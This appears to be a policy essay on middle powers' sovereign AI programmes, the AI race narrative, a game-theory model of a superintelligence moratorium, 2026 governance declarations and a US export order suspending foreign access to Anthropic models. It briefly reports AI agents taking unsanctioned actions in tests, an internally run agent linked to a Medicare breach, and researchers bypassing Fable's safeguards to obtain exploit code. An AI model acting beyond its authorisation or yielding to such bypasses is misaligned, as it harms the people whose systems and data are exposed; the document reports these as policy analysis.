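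Nvidia sells complete data centres, which it calls AI factories, and Stanford HAI counted 25 countries that have them or are getting them. The buyer owns the building and the chips, but switching to a rival's chips would mean rewriting a lot of software, so the buyer is likely to return to Nvidia. OpenAI sells access without ownership. Its 18 country programmes adapt ChatGPT to local needs, and about half also involve data centres, but the customer can't inspect or change the underlying model. OpenAI can also change its plans, as it did when it shelved its Stargate UK project.

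American cloud companies offer customers several degrees of separation from the vendor. In the mildest, the vendor still runs the service but the customer holds the encryption keys. Microsoft and Amazon promise to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, which implies that Washington could issue one. In a stronger version, a local company runs the cloud on American technology. For example, S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, uses Google's. Intelligence agencies and armies use the strongest version, a standalone system with no link to the vendor's network.

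A standalone system should keep working through a sudden cut-off, though Stanford HAI notes doubts about how separate some of them are. It gives no protection if the vendor stops supplying new chips and models and the old ones gradually fall behind. The insurance therefore still has value despite the finding, but it covers an emergency of months better than a dispute of years. The brief reviewed only selected products from public information and did not measure anyone's dependence, so the evidence does not support a more precise estimate than "often".

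Benaich (2025), a venture investor, wrote that the harder countries push for independence in AI, the more dependent they become. This goes too far. A country that rents all its AI capacity and one that owns a data centre full of American chips both depend on the United States, but the second can run an open-weight model on its own hardware at short notice. In *Visions of Sovereign AI*, Brause and Mulani allow for such differences, ranking South Korea, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE as partially sovereign, ahead of the EU and Britain.

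### How large the programmes are

South Korea, Japan, France and the Gulf states have some of the most ambitious programmes. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment that governments have disclosed, and ten countries account for about 90%. The index's totals mix money already spent with plans and announcements, so they overstate what exists.

Meta is a useful comparison because it also builds its own models. It reported about $72 billion of capital spending in 2025, or nearly $200 million a day, and in January 2026 it forecast at least $115 billion for 2026. The table uses the 2025 figure.

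| Programme | Cost | Chips | Time Meta took to spend as much in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: Adastra2 supercomputer | $26 million | 112 from AMD | 3 hours |
| France: Jean Zay supercomputer upgrade | $44 million | 1,456 Nvidia H100 | 5 hours |
| Japan: ABCI 3.0 supercomputer | $226 million | about 3,000 Nvidia H200 | 27 hours |
| UAE: Abu Dhabi government cloud | $3.5 billion | over 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 18 days |
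| UAE: Stargate UAE | $20 billion | not given | 3 months |
| South Korea: investment announced in June 2025 | $75 billion | not given | 1 year |

The costs and chip counts come from CNAS for Adastra2 and Abu Dhabi, from Chavez for Jean Zay and ABCI, and from Benaich for Stargate UAE. The comparison is rough because Meta's data centres also run its social networks, and the national sums usually cover several years. Spread over five years, South Korea's $75 billion would be $15 billion a year, about a fifth of Meta's 2025 spending. The Abu Dhabi budget is more than $800,000 per chip, so it must pay for a lot besides chips.

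Meta's C$13 billion data centre in Alberta will be the company's largest outside the United States, according to ABC News' *Meta plans billions for first AI data center in Canada* (2026). It costs more than six times the C$2 billion Ottawa is spending on compute, which is about what Meta spent in a week in 2025. The Government of Alberta promises 300 permanent jobs and about C$250 million a year in benefits to the province in *Meta makes historic investment in Alberta* (2026). That is a decent return for a host, but hosting the data centre gives Canada no say over what Meta trains there.

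South Korea's national AI programme looks the most like racing. It is meant to make the country one of the top three AI powers, a goal it could meet by coming third. Under the programme, a group led by the phone company SK Telecom released A.X K1 in December 2025. The model has 519 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the group trained it from scratch for about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. That is at most about 112,000 chip-days. A cluster of 100,000 such chips could do the same amount of computing in a little over a day, and American developers have had clusters of roughly that size since 2024.

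Japan's plans are slower and more specialised. Huxiu's *拼不过中美，又不甘依附* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Brookings article on middle powers, reports that Japan's Noetra programme expects to have a model that handles many kinds of data in 2028 and one for robots in fiscal 2030. The plans emphasise factories, ports and hospitals, an approach Brookings recommends because Japan has industrial data that OpenAI lacks.

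France's public supercomputers serve researchers and start-ups. The country's largest project, a campus that would be Europe's biggest for AI, relies on an Abu Dhabi state fund and Nvidia. France's best result is Mistral. According to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, from the newsletter Consensus Drift, six national model projects elsewhere, including Denmark's and Poland's, build on Mistral's models, but none of the new projects announced between February and the end of 2025 did. The Gulf has plenty of chips but few original models. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM derives from Meta's Llama, and Chavez reports that the UAE trained a recent version of its own Falcon model on only about 256 H100 chips.

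Leaving aside Google DeepMind's models, the best model from outside the United States and China probably comes from Mistral, and a fair estimate is that it trails the frontier by a year or more. The best Chinese open-weight models are about half a year behind on cyber tests, so Mistral's open models must trail by more. National models trained from scratch are further back. CNAS reports that all of them "lag far behind", and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, against 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3 from China's Moonshot AI. Parameter counts are only a loose guide to ability, but a fortyfold difference probably reflects a real gap.

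One sign of growing ambition is that the number of models countries train from scratch has roughly doubled each year, and their share of national model projects has risen to about 40%. CNAS attributes this to fear of being cut off. Governments seem to want more complete insurance that is still inexpensive.

### The race as a story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, doubts that even China is racing in the way Washington supposes. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he contrasts the Chinese government's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. (Artificial general intelligence usually means AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he adds that many promoters of the race story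 gain from it through investments and looser regulation, and that the actual race is mostly among American companies.

The promoters gain from the story, which is a good reason to check it but doesn't make it false. What Beijing plans and funds is better evidence, and Späth disagrees about that, treating the American–Chinese contest as real. The size of Kimi K3 also shows that at least one Chinese company is building on a very large scale. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is about the government's aims, and companies can compete hard without a state plan to dominate the world.

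If the story of an AI race overstates China's intentions, it overstates those of Switzerland or Indonesia much more. Believing in a race can also help start one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to join if the story takes hold. A middle power could make the same mistake on a smaller scale and start a frontier programme because its ministers have heard that everyone else has one.

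### How insurance could still feed the race

A programme can affect the frontier without trying to reach it. It could do so through the money it pays leading suppliers, the models it gives away and its effect on politics.

Stanford HAI reports that sovereign AI brings Nvidia roughly $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. In the short term, this spending may slow the race rather than subsidise it. According to CNAS, chip production became the limit on building AI data centres in 2026, so chips sold to governments are unavailable to American developers. If supply is fixed and governments take 14% of Nvidia's chips, ending those purchases could leave other customers with about 16% more (14 ÷ 86). This is an upper limit on how much sovereign buying slows the leading developers, because many "sovereign" customers are phone companies that would buy some chips anyway.

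Over several years the effect probably reverses, since steady government orders give Nvidia and its manufacturers a reason to expand, and the extra chips are available to all buyers. Nvidia courts governments partly because its biggest customers, the cloud companies, are designing their own chips. Nobody appears to have estimated how much capacity government orders have added. At their current share of sales, it would be hard for them to add more than about a sixth, though Stanford HAI cites a projection that sovereign sales will reach $200 billion in the coming years.

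Some of the money reaches a frontier developer more directly. Stargate UAE will run OpenAI's models, so its $20 billion builds capacity for one of the leaders. That is a noticeable but not decisive amount, about 4% of the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced for Stargate in the United States. Importing AI, as Leicht recommends, also sends revenue to the leaders, possibly more than a small national model would cost. All this spending strengthens companies that are already ahead. It does not create the close competitor that the claim about exclusion and racing requires.

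State-backed open-weight models could also matter by giving everyone who is behind a free starting point. Consensus Drift counts 43 of 50 national language model projects that release their weights or plan to. At present the effect on the frontier must be close to zero, because stronger Chinese and American models are already free. A developer in Shenzhen has little reason to build on a Swiss model that performs worse than Qwen.

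This could change if the supply of good free models shrinks. Alibaba has hinted that it may follow Meta in keeping new models closed. Japan, India, Germany and South Korea all have projects to build models from scratch, with ambitions to reach the frontier. A state-backed open model near the frontier would help everyone behind the leaders, but it would also remove some other countries' reason to build. It is hard to say which effect would be larger. Rivals already copy and reverse-engineer new AI quickly, so pulling ahead often speeds up those behind, as two legal scholars point out in a Lawfare critique of the race metaphor.

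The effect on politics is the hardest to estimate. A government with a national champion may favour speed over safety rules. In 2023 the French and German governments supported fundraising by Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. Late that year, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued that rules which impede innovation could damage a country's prospects in AI. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that protecting the companies was part of the motive. Small programmes can therefore produce pressure against safety rules out of proportion to their budgets, though the EU still passed the act in 2024, with duties for developers of general-purpose models.

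In the United States, the same argument has had more powerful backers and has focused on China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from both parties in Congress and argues that talk of an arms race has led Washington to sacrifice domestic rules. Advertisements for a moratorium on state AI laws warned against letting China get the upper hand. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which shares its research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, traces the message through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. None of these examples presents a South Korean or French programme as the threat, and American companies would have little need for one to make their case.

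CNAS, which takes competition with China seriously, sees these programmes mainly as a market for American technology. It advises the US government to make access to that technology more predictable and to help partners build their AI with it. This suggests that CNAS does not see countries such as South Korea or the UAE as rivals at the frontier.

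## The case that exposed countries will try to slow the race

A country that cannot lead in AI can also try to slow down the leaders. It would lose little from a limit on frontier AI, and the limit would lower its risk of suffering a catastrophe that began abroad. If many excluded countries reason this way, exclusion leads them to push for limits instead of joining the race.

The reasoning is strongest for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically useful work. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. The reasoning is weaker for today's harms, because a ban on models that help criminals break into networks would also take away the coding help that an excluded country rents from the same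 suppliers.

### A game in which pausing can pay

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence usually say that each state does better by continuing to develop it, whatever its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its game, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once whether to race or pause.

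A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built. A state that pauses and wins has no such risk, but pausing slows it down and makes winning less likely if its rival races. The 15% is an estimate from surveys of AI researchers, so it measures opinion. The payoffs are:

- 1 for winning safely
- 1 − W for losing to a rival who wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the loser gets nothing)
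- −C for both states if the winner loses control, where C can be larger than 1

Racing helps a state when it turns a loss into a win, which is worth W. It hurts because 15% of the racer's wins become disasters. If the rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when

C ≥ W × (1 − P) × (1 − e^(−B)) ÷ (1 − s) − 1

Here P is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, s is the chance that a racer's win is safe (0.85), and B is the boost from racing. B equals (1 − s) ÷ σ, where σ is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the rival races, the condition for pausing is stricter, and s × (e^B − 1) replaces (1 − e^(−B)).

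Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following thresholds. The first row has two equal states, W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses, when C is at least | Pause even if the rival races, when C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, loser gets nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Same, but W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Same as the first row, but σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning | any value | 1.4 |
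| Laggard with a 12% chance of winning | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If the two states are equal and the loser gets nothing, their choices depend on C, the harm of losing control divided by the benefit of winning. If both put C below 1.6, both race. If both put it above 8.9, both pause without needing any promise from the other. In between, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to stop. Anyone who takes extinction seriously should put C well above 1.6, so on these numbers the obstacle to a moratorium is mostly a lack of trust.

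The last two rows fit less well with the idea that countries that are behind want restraint. If C lies between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion".

But no middle power has close to a 12% chance of winning, so in this game it would be a bystander. The payoffs can be extended to cover that case. If the two leaders pause, a bystander gets 1 − W. If they race, it gets 0.85 × (1 − W) − 0.15 × C. The pause is better by 0.15 × (1 − W + C), which is positive for any C above zero. So a bystander should want the leaders to pause even if it thinks a disaster would be fairly mild.

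The leaders also prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. By the same arithmetic, they gain slightly more from a pause than an excluded country does, because they have a chance of winning the prize. Unlike the leaders, excluded countries have no temptation to cheat on a pause.

This result depends on the model's generous assumption that a mutual pause still ends with somebody building superintelligence safely, and that no country loses anything by waiting. In practice, a country that hopes to get new medicines and faster growth from abroad loses something while it waits, and a poor country may lose more than a rich one. With those losses included, a small C would no longer be enough.

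The paper also argues that states increasingly believe losing control of AI would harm them. It cites a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit. Signing a statement demands little of the signatories, though, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which the paper also cites. The paper is more useful as an account of what a moratorium would require than as evidence that one is near.

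Finally, the paper suggests that a game with more players would leave less room for a rational moratorium. If so, a middle power that builds its own serious programme makes a pause harder to reach, even though it ought to want one.

### Markets, chips, law and diplomacy

Countries that want the leaders to pause need some way to influence them, and the most obvious is market access. A government can refuse to let a company sell AI unless the company meets safety rules, as the EU does in its AI Act. This slows development only if the rules change the model itself. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute about whether the EU's rules do. One side says a company can sell the same model everywhere and just write more documentation for Europe. The other says the EU's code of practice for general-purpose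 AI covers how a company builds and tests the model, so following the code worldwide is cheaper.

Some countries also hold parts of the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands with ASML. A post by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could enforce a halt without worldwide agreement. But the halt MIRI proposes depends on great powers. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the United States and China as essential members, who could then bring in or suppress everyone else.

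Countries could also use their leverage over chips for purposes other than slowing the race. The research group Forethought advises middle powers to use their leverage to get frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies get, and later to ensure that a superintelligence would refuse to help the United States or China disempower them. A government cannot easily threaten to cut off a supplier's chips while asking that supplier for better service. Many governments have already chosen a side. Japan, South Korea and the EU are among the 24 signatories of Pax Silica, a supply-chain pact that Washington leads. Brookings reports that the EU joined in late June 2026, after initial opposition from France.

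Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that campaign on AI risk, have designed a treaty that would start without either superpower. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop importing their AI services. Penalties would rise from sanctions to full economic isolation as an outsider came closer to superintelligence. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. The treaty would take effect once members had 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. By a rough count, India and the EU together would just meet both conditions. Rich middle powers alone could reach the output figure but not the population figure.

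Washington could break up such a coalition by pressing its members one at a time, offering each a better deal for leaving early. Anton Leicht makes a similar objection in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. His case for importing AI also assumes that middle powers cannot match the leaders, and he praises the treaty's designers for being honest about how much force it would take. But he concludes that governments would never accept the treaty, since it gives members no way out and rewards any who defect.

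Leicht objects that milder pressure doesn't work and also does harm. The EU has delayed enforcement of the AI Act several times, and a developer who finds a rule too burdensome can ask the American government to intervene. The UN cannot act against a major power's wishes. Foreign rules work best when officials settle the details before politicians notice, and AI is now too prominent for that. Foreign pressure does harm because it lets American opponents of safety rules dismiss them as European imports. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he agrees most countries face the risks of AI without many of its benefits, but he thinks they should focus on defences and on using AI well.

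He makes an exception for countries in the chip supply chain, which he says "have real leverage", though using it would be "economically suicidal". He still worries that a country might do it if AI damaged it badly enough. So even a sceptic thinks exclusion could drive a country to a desperate attempt to stop the race, which would destabilise the world.

The objection is convincing about whether middle powers can force developers to change, since there is no well-known case of one making an American developer change a frontier model against the wishes of both the company and Washington. It is less convincing about whether they can persuade developers, because companies sometimes want common rules for their own reasons.

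### What these countries have put into law

Schwab and colleagues examined how much force middle powers' rules have. They read the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, and recorded each provision separately. They also recorded confirmed absences, so a gap in the data means they looked and found no provision. Their count, as of 30 July 2026, covers provisions on assessing the most serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting some uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

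| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with provisions in at least three areas | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with provisions in all four areas | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area | 5 of 20 |
| Provisions that are binding law | 22% |
| Jurisdictions outside the EU that legally require developers to evaluate their models | none |

The rules mostly apply to businesses that use AI, because regulators already supervised those businesses. Prohibitions target what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so authorities usually have to wait for harm before they can act. Governments have set up bodies to evaluate models, but almost none of these bodies has the power to act on its findings.

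These counts fit Leicht's view that middle powers can't control developers abroad, but they also fit the simpler explanation that most governments haven't tried very hard. Schwab and colleagues note that for many of them, getting a fair share of AI's benefits is the more pressing problem. Some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample are in drafts from Kenya and Nigeria. The restraint argument would predict this, since both countries are far too poor to build frontier AI, but a government gives up very little by writing a draft.

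Australia is the best example of restraint after a direct harm. It responded to the Medicare breach with a taskforce, a rapid review and a plan for an AI safety law, none of which is a programme to build a rival to OpenAI. Prime Minister Albanese also joined other leaders in publishing a call for control of frontier AI on 21 September 2026, two days after his office learned of the breach and before he had told the public.

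The breach may have had little to do with his signature, because leaders normally agree such texts well in advance. The text mentions AI systems gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems, but other incidents could have prompted that. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute had reported 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned actions during its tests, and two frontier developers had published similar accounts.

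### The statements of autumn 2026

The leaders of two small countries, Norway's prime minister and Finland's president, started the September call. Finland counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at launch (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A day later the total was 21 countries (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States, China, France, Britain and Japan were not on the launch list.

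The leaders asked companies for independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release. They asked governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of ability. They said stronger oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, so they want both limits on AI and a larger share of its benefits.

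On 23 September, France convened a high-level meeting on AI as that month's president of the UN Security Council. The permanent members disagreed. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI's abilities must not grow faster than people's capacity to understand and control them, and asked for common rules under the UN. Britain's foreign secretary said AI's benefits depended on regulation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

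The companies building frontier AI took positions closer to those of the excluded countries than to Washington's. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards and fast reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and a way for states to verify what frontier models can do (see Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026).

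VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day in early December. This weakens the link between exclusion and restraint. If the leading companies also ask for limits, fear of the technology explains much of the pressure for restraint, and a country's place in the race explains less. Companies may also want a single set of rules that binds their rivals, rather than different rules in each market.

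France's own statement came on 9 November, when Macron gathered governments and companies in Paris. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), better known as the Paris Call, contains these commitments:

- **Evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish findings that are not sensitive, in a standard format.
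- **Responsibility.** Signatories will comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation. Developers will disclose known risks and have ways to shut down a model, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise a need for clear legal responsibility when large-scale harm crosses borders.
- **Warning.** Signatories will share information about serious incidents and set up early warning systems. Governments will offer safe channels for whistleblowers.

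If OpenAI had honoured these commitments in June, Australia would probably have heard about the Medicare breach sooner. The agent was running internally, and the duty to have a shutdown mechanism now covers internal use too. But the text is heavily qualified. Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and signatories will explore whether a cooperation mechanism on incidents would help. The text sets no deadlines or penalties, and no limit on how capable a model may become. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks means of enforcement. The declaration also drops the September call's idea of an international institution, perhaps because companies had to sign this text too.

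The latest published list, from 10 November, has nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six governments but adds the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil society groups, including Bengio's LawZero. The declaration is still open to new signatures.

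Only five of the 20 countries behind the September call are among the nine governments. Australia and Germany are missing, as are the United States and China. Google, Meta, xAI and all the Chinese developers are also absent. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). That would put the standards before the United States and China, which can ignore a declaration from Paris without consequence.

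### Building and signing at the same time

France and Canada signed the Paris Call while funding their own AI, and their national champions, Mistral and Cohere, also signed it. Macron's December appeal for Europe to compete in AI came within a month of the Paris Call.

Other governments and advisers also combine building AI capability with governing AI. Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November to cooperate on compute and defence as well as on AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The former British foreign secretary Hague (2026) advises middle powers to agree shared norms and to "cultivate sovereign power". Bengio wants democracies to build advanced AI together and governments to license it.

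Countries in the moratorium game can only race or pause, but in practice a country well behind the frontier can build AI and still support a limit on the leaders. Schwab and colleagues count France and Canada as middle powers because Mistral and Cohere probably train their models with less computing than the 10^26 operations that California's law sets as the frontier threshold. A rule that applied only above that threshold would leave both companies free to continue. Building AI can also help a country enforce a limit, because its government needs skilled staff and some computing to test other developers' models. Some safety advocates have hesitated to support more computing projects in Europe because they might create another competitor. Leicht calls this a bad reason to oppose the projects, though he thinks they are a poor investment.

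The conflict arises when a rule would apply to a country's own company, as it did with Mistral during the 2023 negotiations over the EU's AI Act. A government's support for restraint is therefore easier to believe when it would lose something under the rule, and the 2026 statements contain few demands. If training runs were capped at the size of today's frontier, France would lose almost nothing for a year or more. The United Arab Emirates, which signed the September call, would lose some of the return on its investment in Stargate.

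## Does losing access make governments build?

Declarations are easy for governments to make, so their actions after losing access to AI are better evidence of how exclusion affects them. In June 2026 the United States cut foreigners off from two American AI models for 18 days. Since October 2022 it has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The first case shows how countries without a frontier developer react to a sudden loss of access, and the second shows how a large country with its own AI industry responds over several years.

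### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only approved members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software against attack, could use it. On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive, which legally restricts supplying a product or technology to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

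| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | The White House sets up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department sends its order, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the order |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress ask for its legal and factual basis |
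| 23 June | A customer sues to overturn it |
| 26 June | A second letter exempts selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the department to require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

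Both grounds are shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the second covers only certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the order covered every foreign national. The regulations also restrict the "release" of technology, but Fable's users never receive the model's parameters or code. The department itself had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department the power to restrict remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have it. These objections don't help foreign customers much, because a court could strike down such an order only after the service had stopped.

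The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software weaknesses. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic found that every other model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation carries out such assessments. According to Anthropic, the centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The government has not published an evaluation that would settle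 the matter. Members of Congress (2026) from both parties had asked for one, and had also asked whether the capability was unique to Anthropic's models.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and promised the government earlier access to future models. Foreign governments got Fable back on terms they had no part in negotiating. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate, so the threat remained after the order was lifted.

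Mythos 5 took longer to return. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access on 26 June, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), but foreign partners had to wait. Mythos was the more valuable model for a ministry trying to protect its networks, and exclusion from it lasted more than 18 days.

### India asks for access and tests substitutes

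India has the best-documented response, though its government was already building when the order came. According to PIB, the government's press office, the cabinet approved a national programme called the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with 103.7 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion) over five years. By early 2026 the programme had gathered 38,000 AI chips, against an initial target of 10,000, and was renting them out at a subsidised 65 rupees an hour. It had also chosen twelve organisations to develop models, according to Kashmir Life's *IndiaAI Mission*. At its AI summit in February, the government described more compute as the next phase of its strategy.

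Within two days, the order had prompted proposals for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year and calls to use open-source and Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. The proposed fund would spend about 24 times the mission's yearly average. The government reportedly asked its policy think tank, NITI Aayog, to look for gaps in the country's AI strategy (Kumar, in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*). Abhay Karandikar, a NITI Aayog member, told the news agency PTI that the episode showed India must become self-reliant, Outlook Business reported. In July the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised more compute but gave no figure, according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026).

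The mission's funding had not increased by autumn. In mid-October, Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) still listed the mission's budget at the 2024 figure, about what Meta spent in five or six days of 2025.

By 6 August the mission had selected 20 proposals, for 12 large models that handle several kinds of data and 8 small language models (ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026)). The mission already had 12 teams, so the eight additions may well be the small models. Selecting teams usually takes months, so officials probably began choosing the new ones before June.

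On 26 November the Indian government launched Chariot-1, built by one of the first four teams selected by the IndiaAI Mission. According to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), the developers trained its language and speech models from scratch in India. Their main innovation is a shared alphabet of 350 letters that covers 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts. Models read text in short pieces called tokens, and OpenAI's method needs up to 2.5 times as many tokens for Indian text as the shared alphabet does. The developers report a gain of 5% to 8% on Indian languages for the same amount of compute. Versions of the model run on laptops and phones. Chariot-1 is useful for Indian languages, but nothing about it suggests an attempt to overtake OpenAI.

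India's largest new commitment after the order was a second semiconductor programme worth 1.27 trillion rupees, roughly $13 billion, which the cabinet approved on 15 July (Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026)). The order may have eased the programme's approval, but planning had begun earlier. Indian leaders had been promising a second phase since 2025, and a government can't design a scheme of that size in the 33 days between the order and the approval.

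The order's clearest effect was a much cheaper measure than building a model. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the technology ministry began testing critical government code with other AI models, which its top civil servant, S. Krishnan, put at 60–70% as capable as Mythos. No published test supports that percentage, and it is unclear what 60% of a model's ability would mean. The national cyber emergency team set up a "war room" for the work. Krishnan linked the effort directly to the wait for Mythos and called it a "dry run", according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (IANS, 2026). Officials were preparing for Washington to grant them access to Mythos, and getting that access remained a priority.

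Indian companies looked for other suppliers too. Gupta reports that interest in the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Qwen is growing, and that India is thought to be Anthropic's second-largest market. Companies that move may not return soon, because switching back means new tests, training and sometimes regulatory approval. Even a short cut-off can therefore leave the supplier without those customers after service is restored.

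By November India had still not made frontier AI its stated goal. Vaishnaw said the country wanted to be the "application capital" of the world, using AI in farming, health care and education (Webindia123's *India focused on becoming AI application capital of the world* (2026)). A plan for an Indian AI chip was still being finalised.

### The four governments compared

The European Commission proposed the EU's main programme, the Technological Sovereignty Package, on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package has a target of €422 billion in investment over ten years, and one of its two laws is meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Nolan reports that the Commission had not settled who would pay. The draft would require a strong European sovereignty standard for only about 10% of cloud contracts. Caffarra, who leads a group of European technology firms,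 said the Commission had weakened the package under pressure from Washington. The June order could still affect the final laws, and an increase in that 10% would be one sign that it had.

Britain had promised in January 2025 to increase its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, and later set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, but British users still lost access. After the order, the former security minister Tom Tugendhat complained that the country had put safety ahead of building AI capacity. Canada's C$2 billion compute programme dates from 2024.

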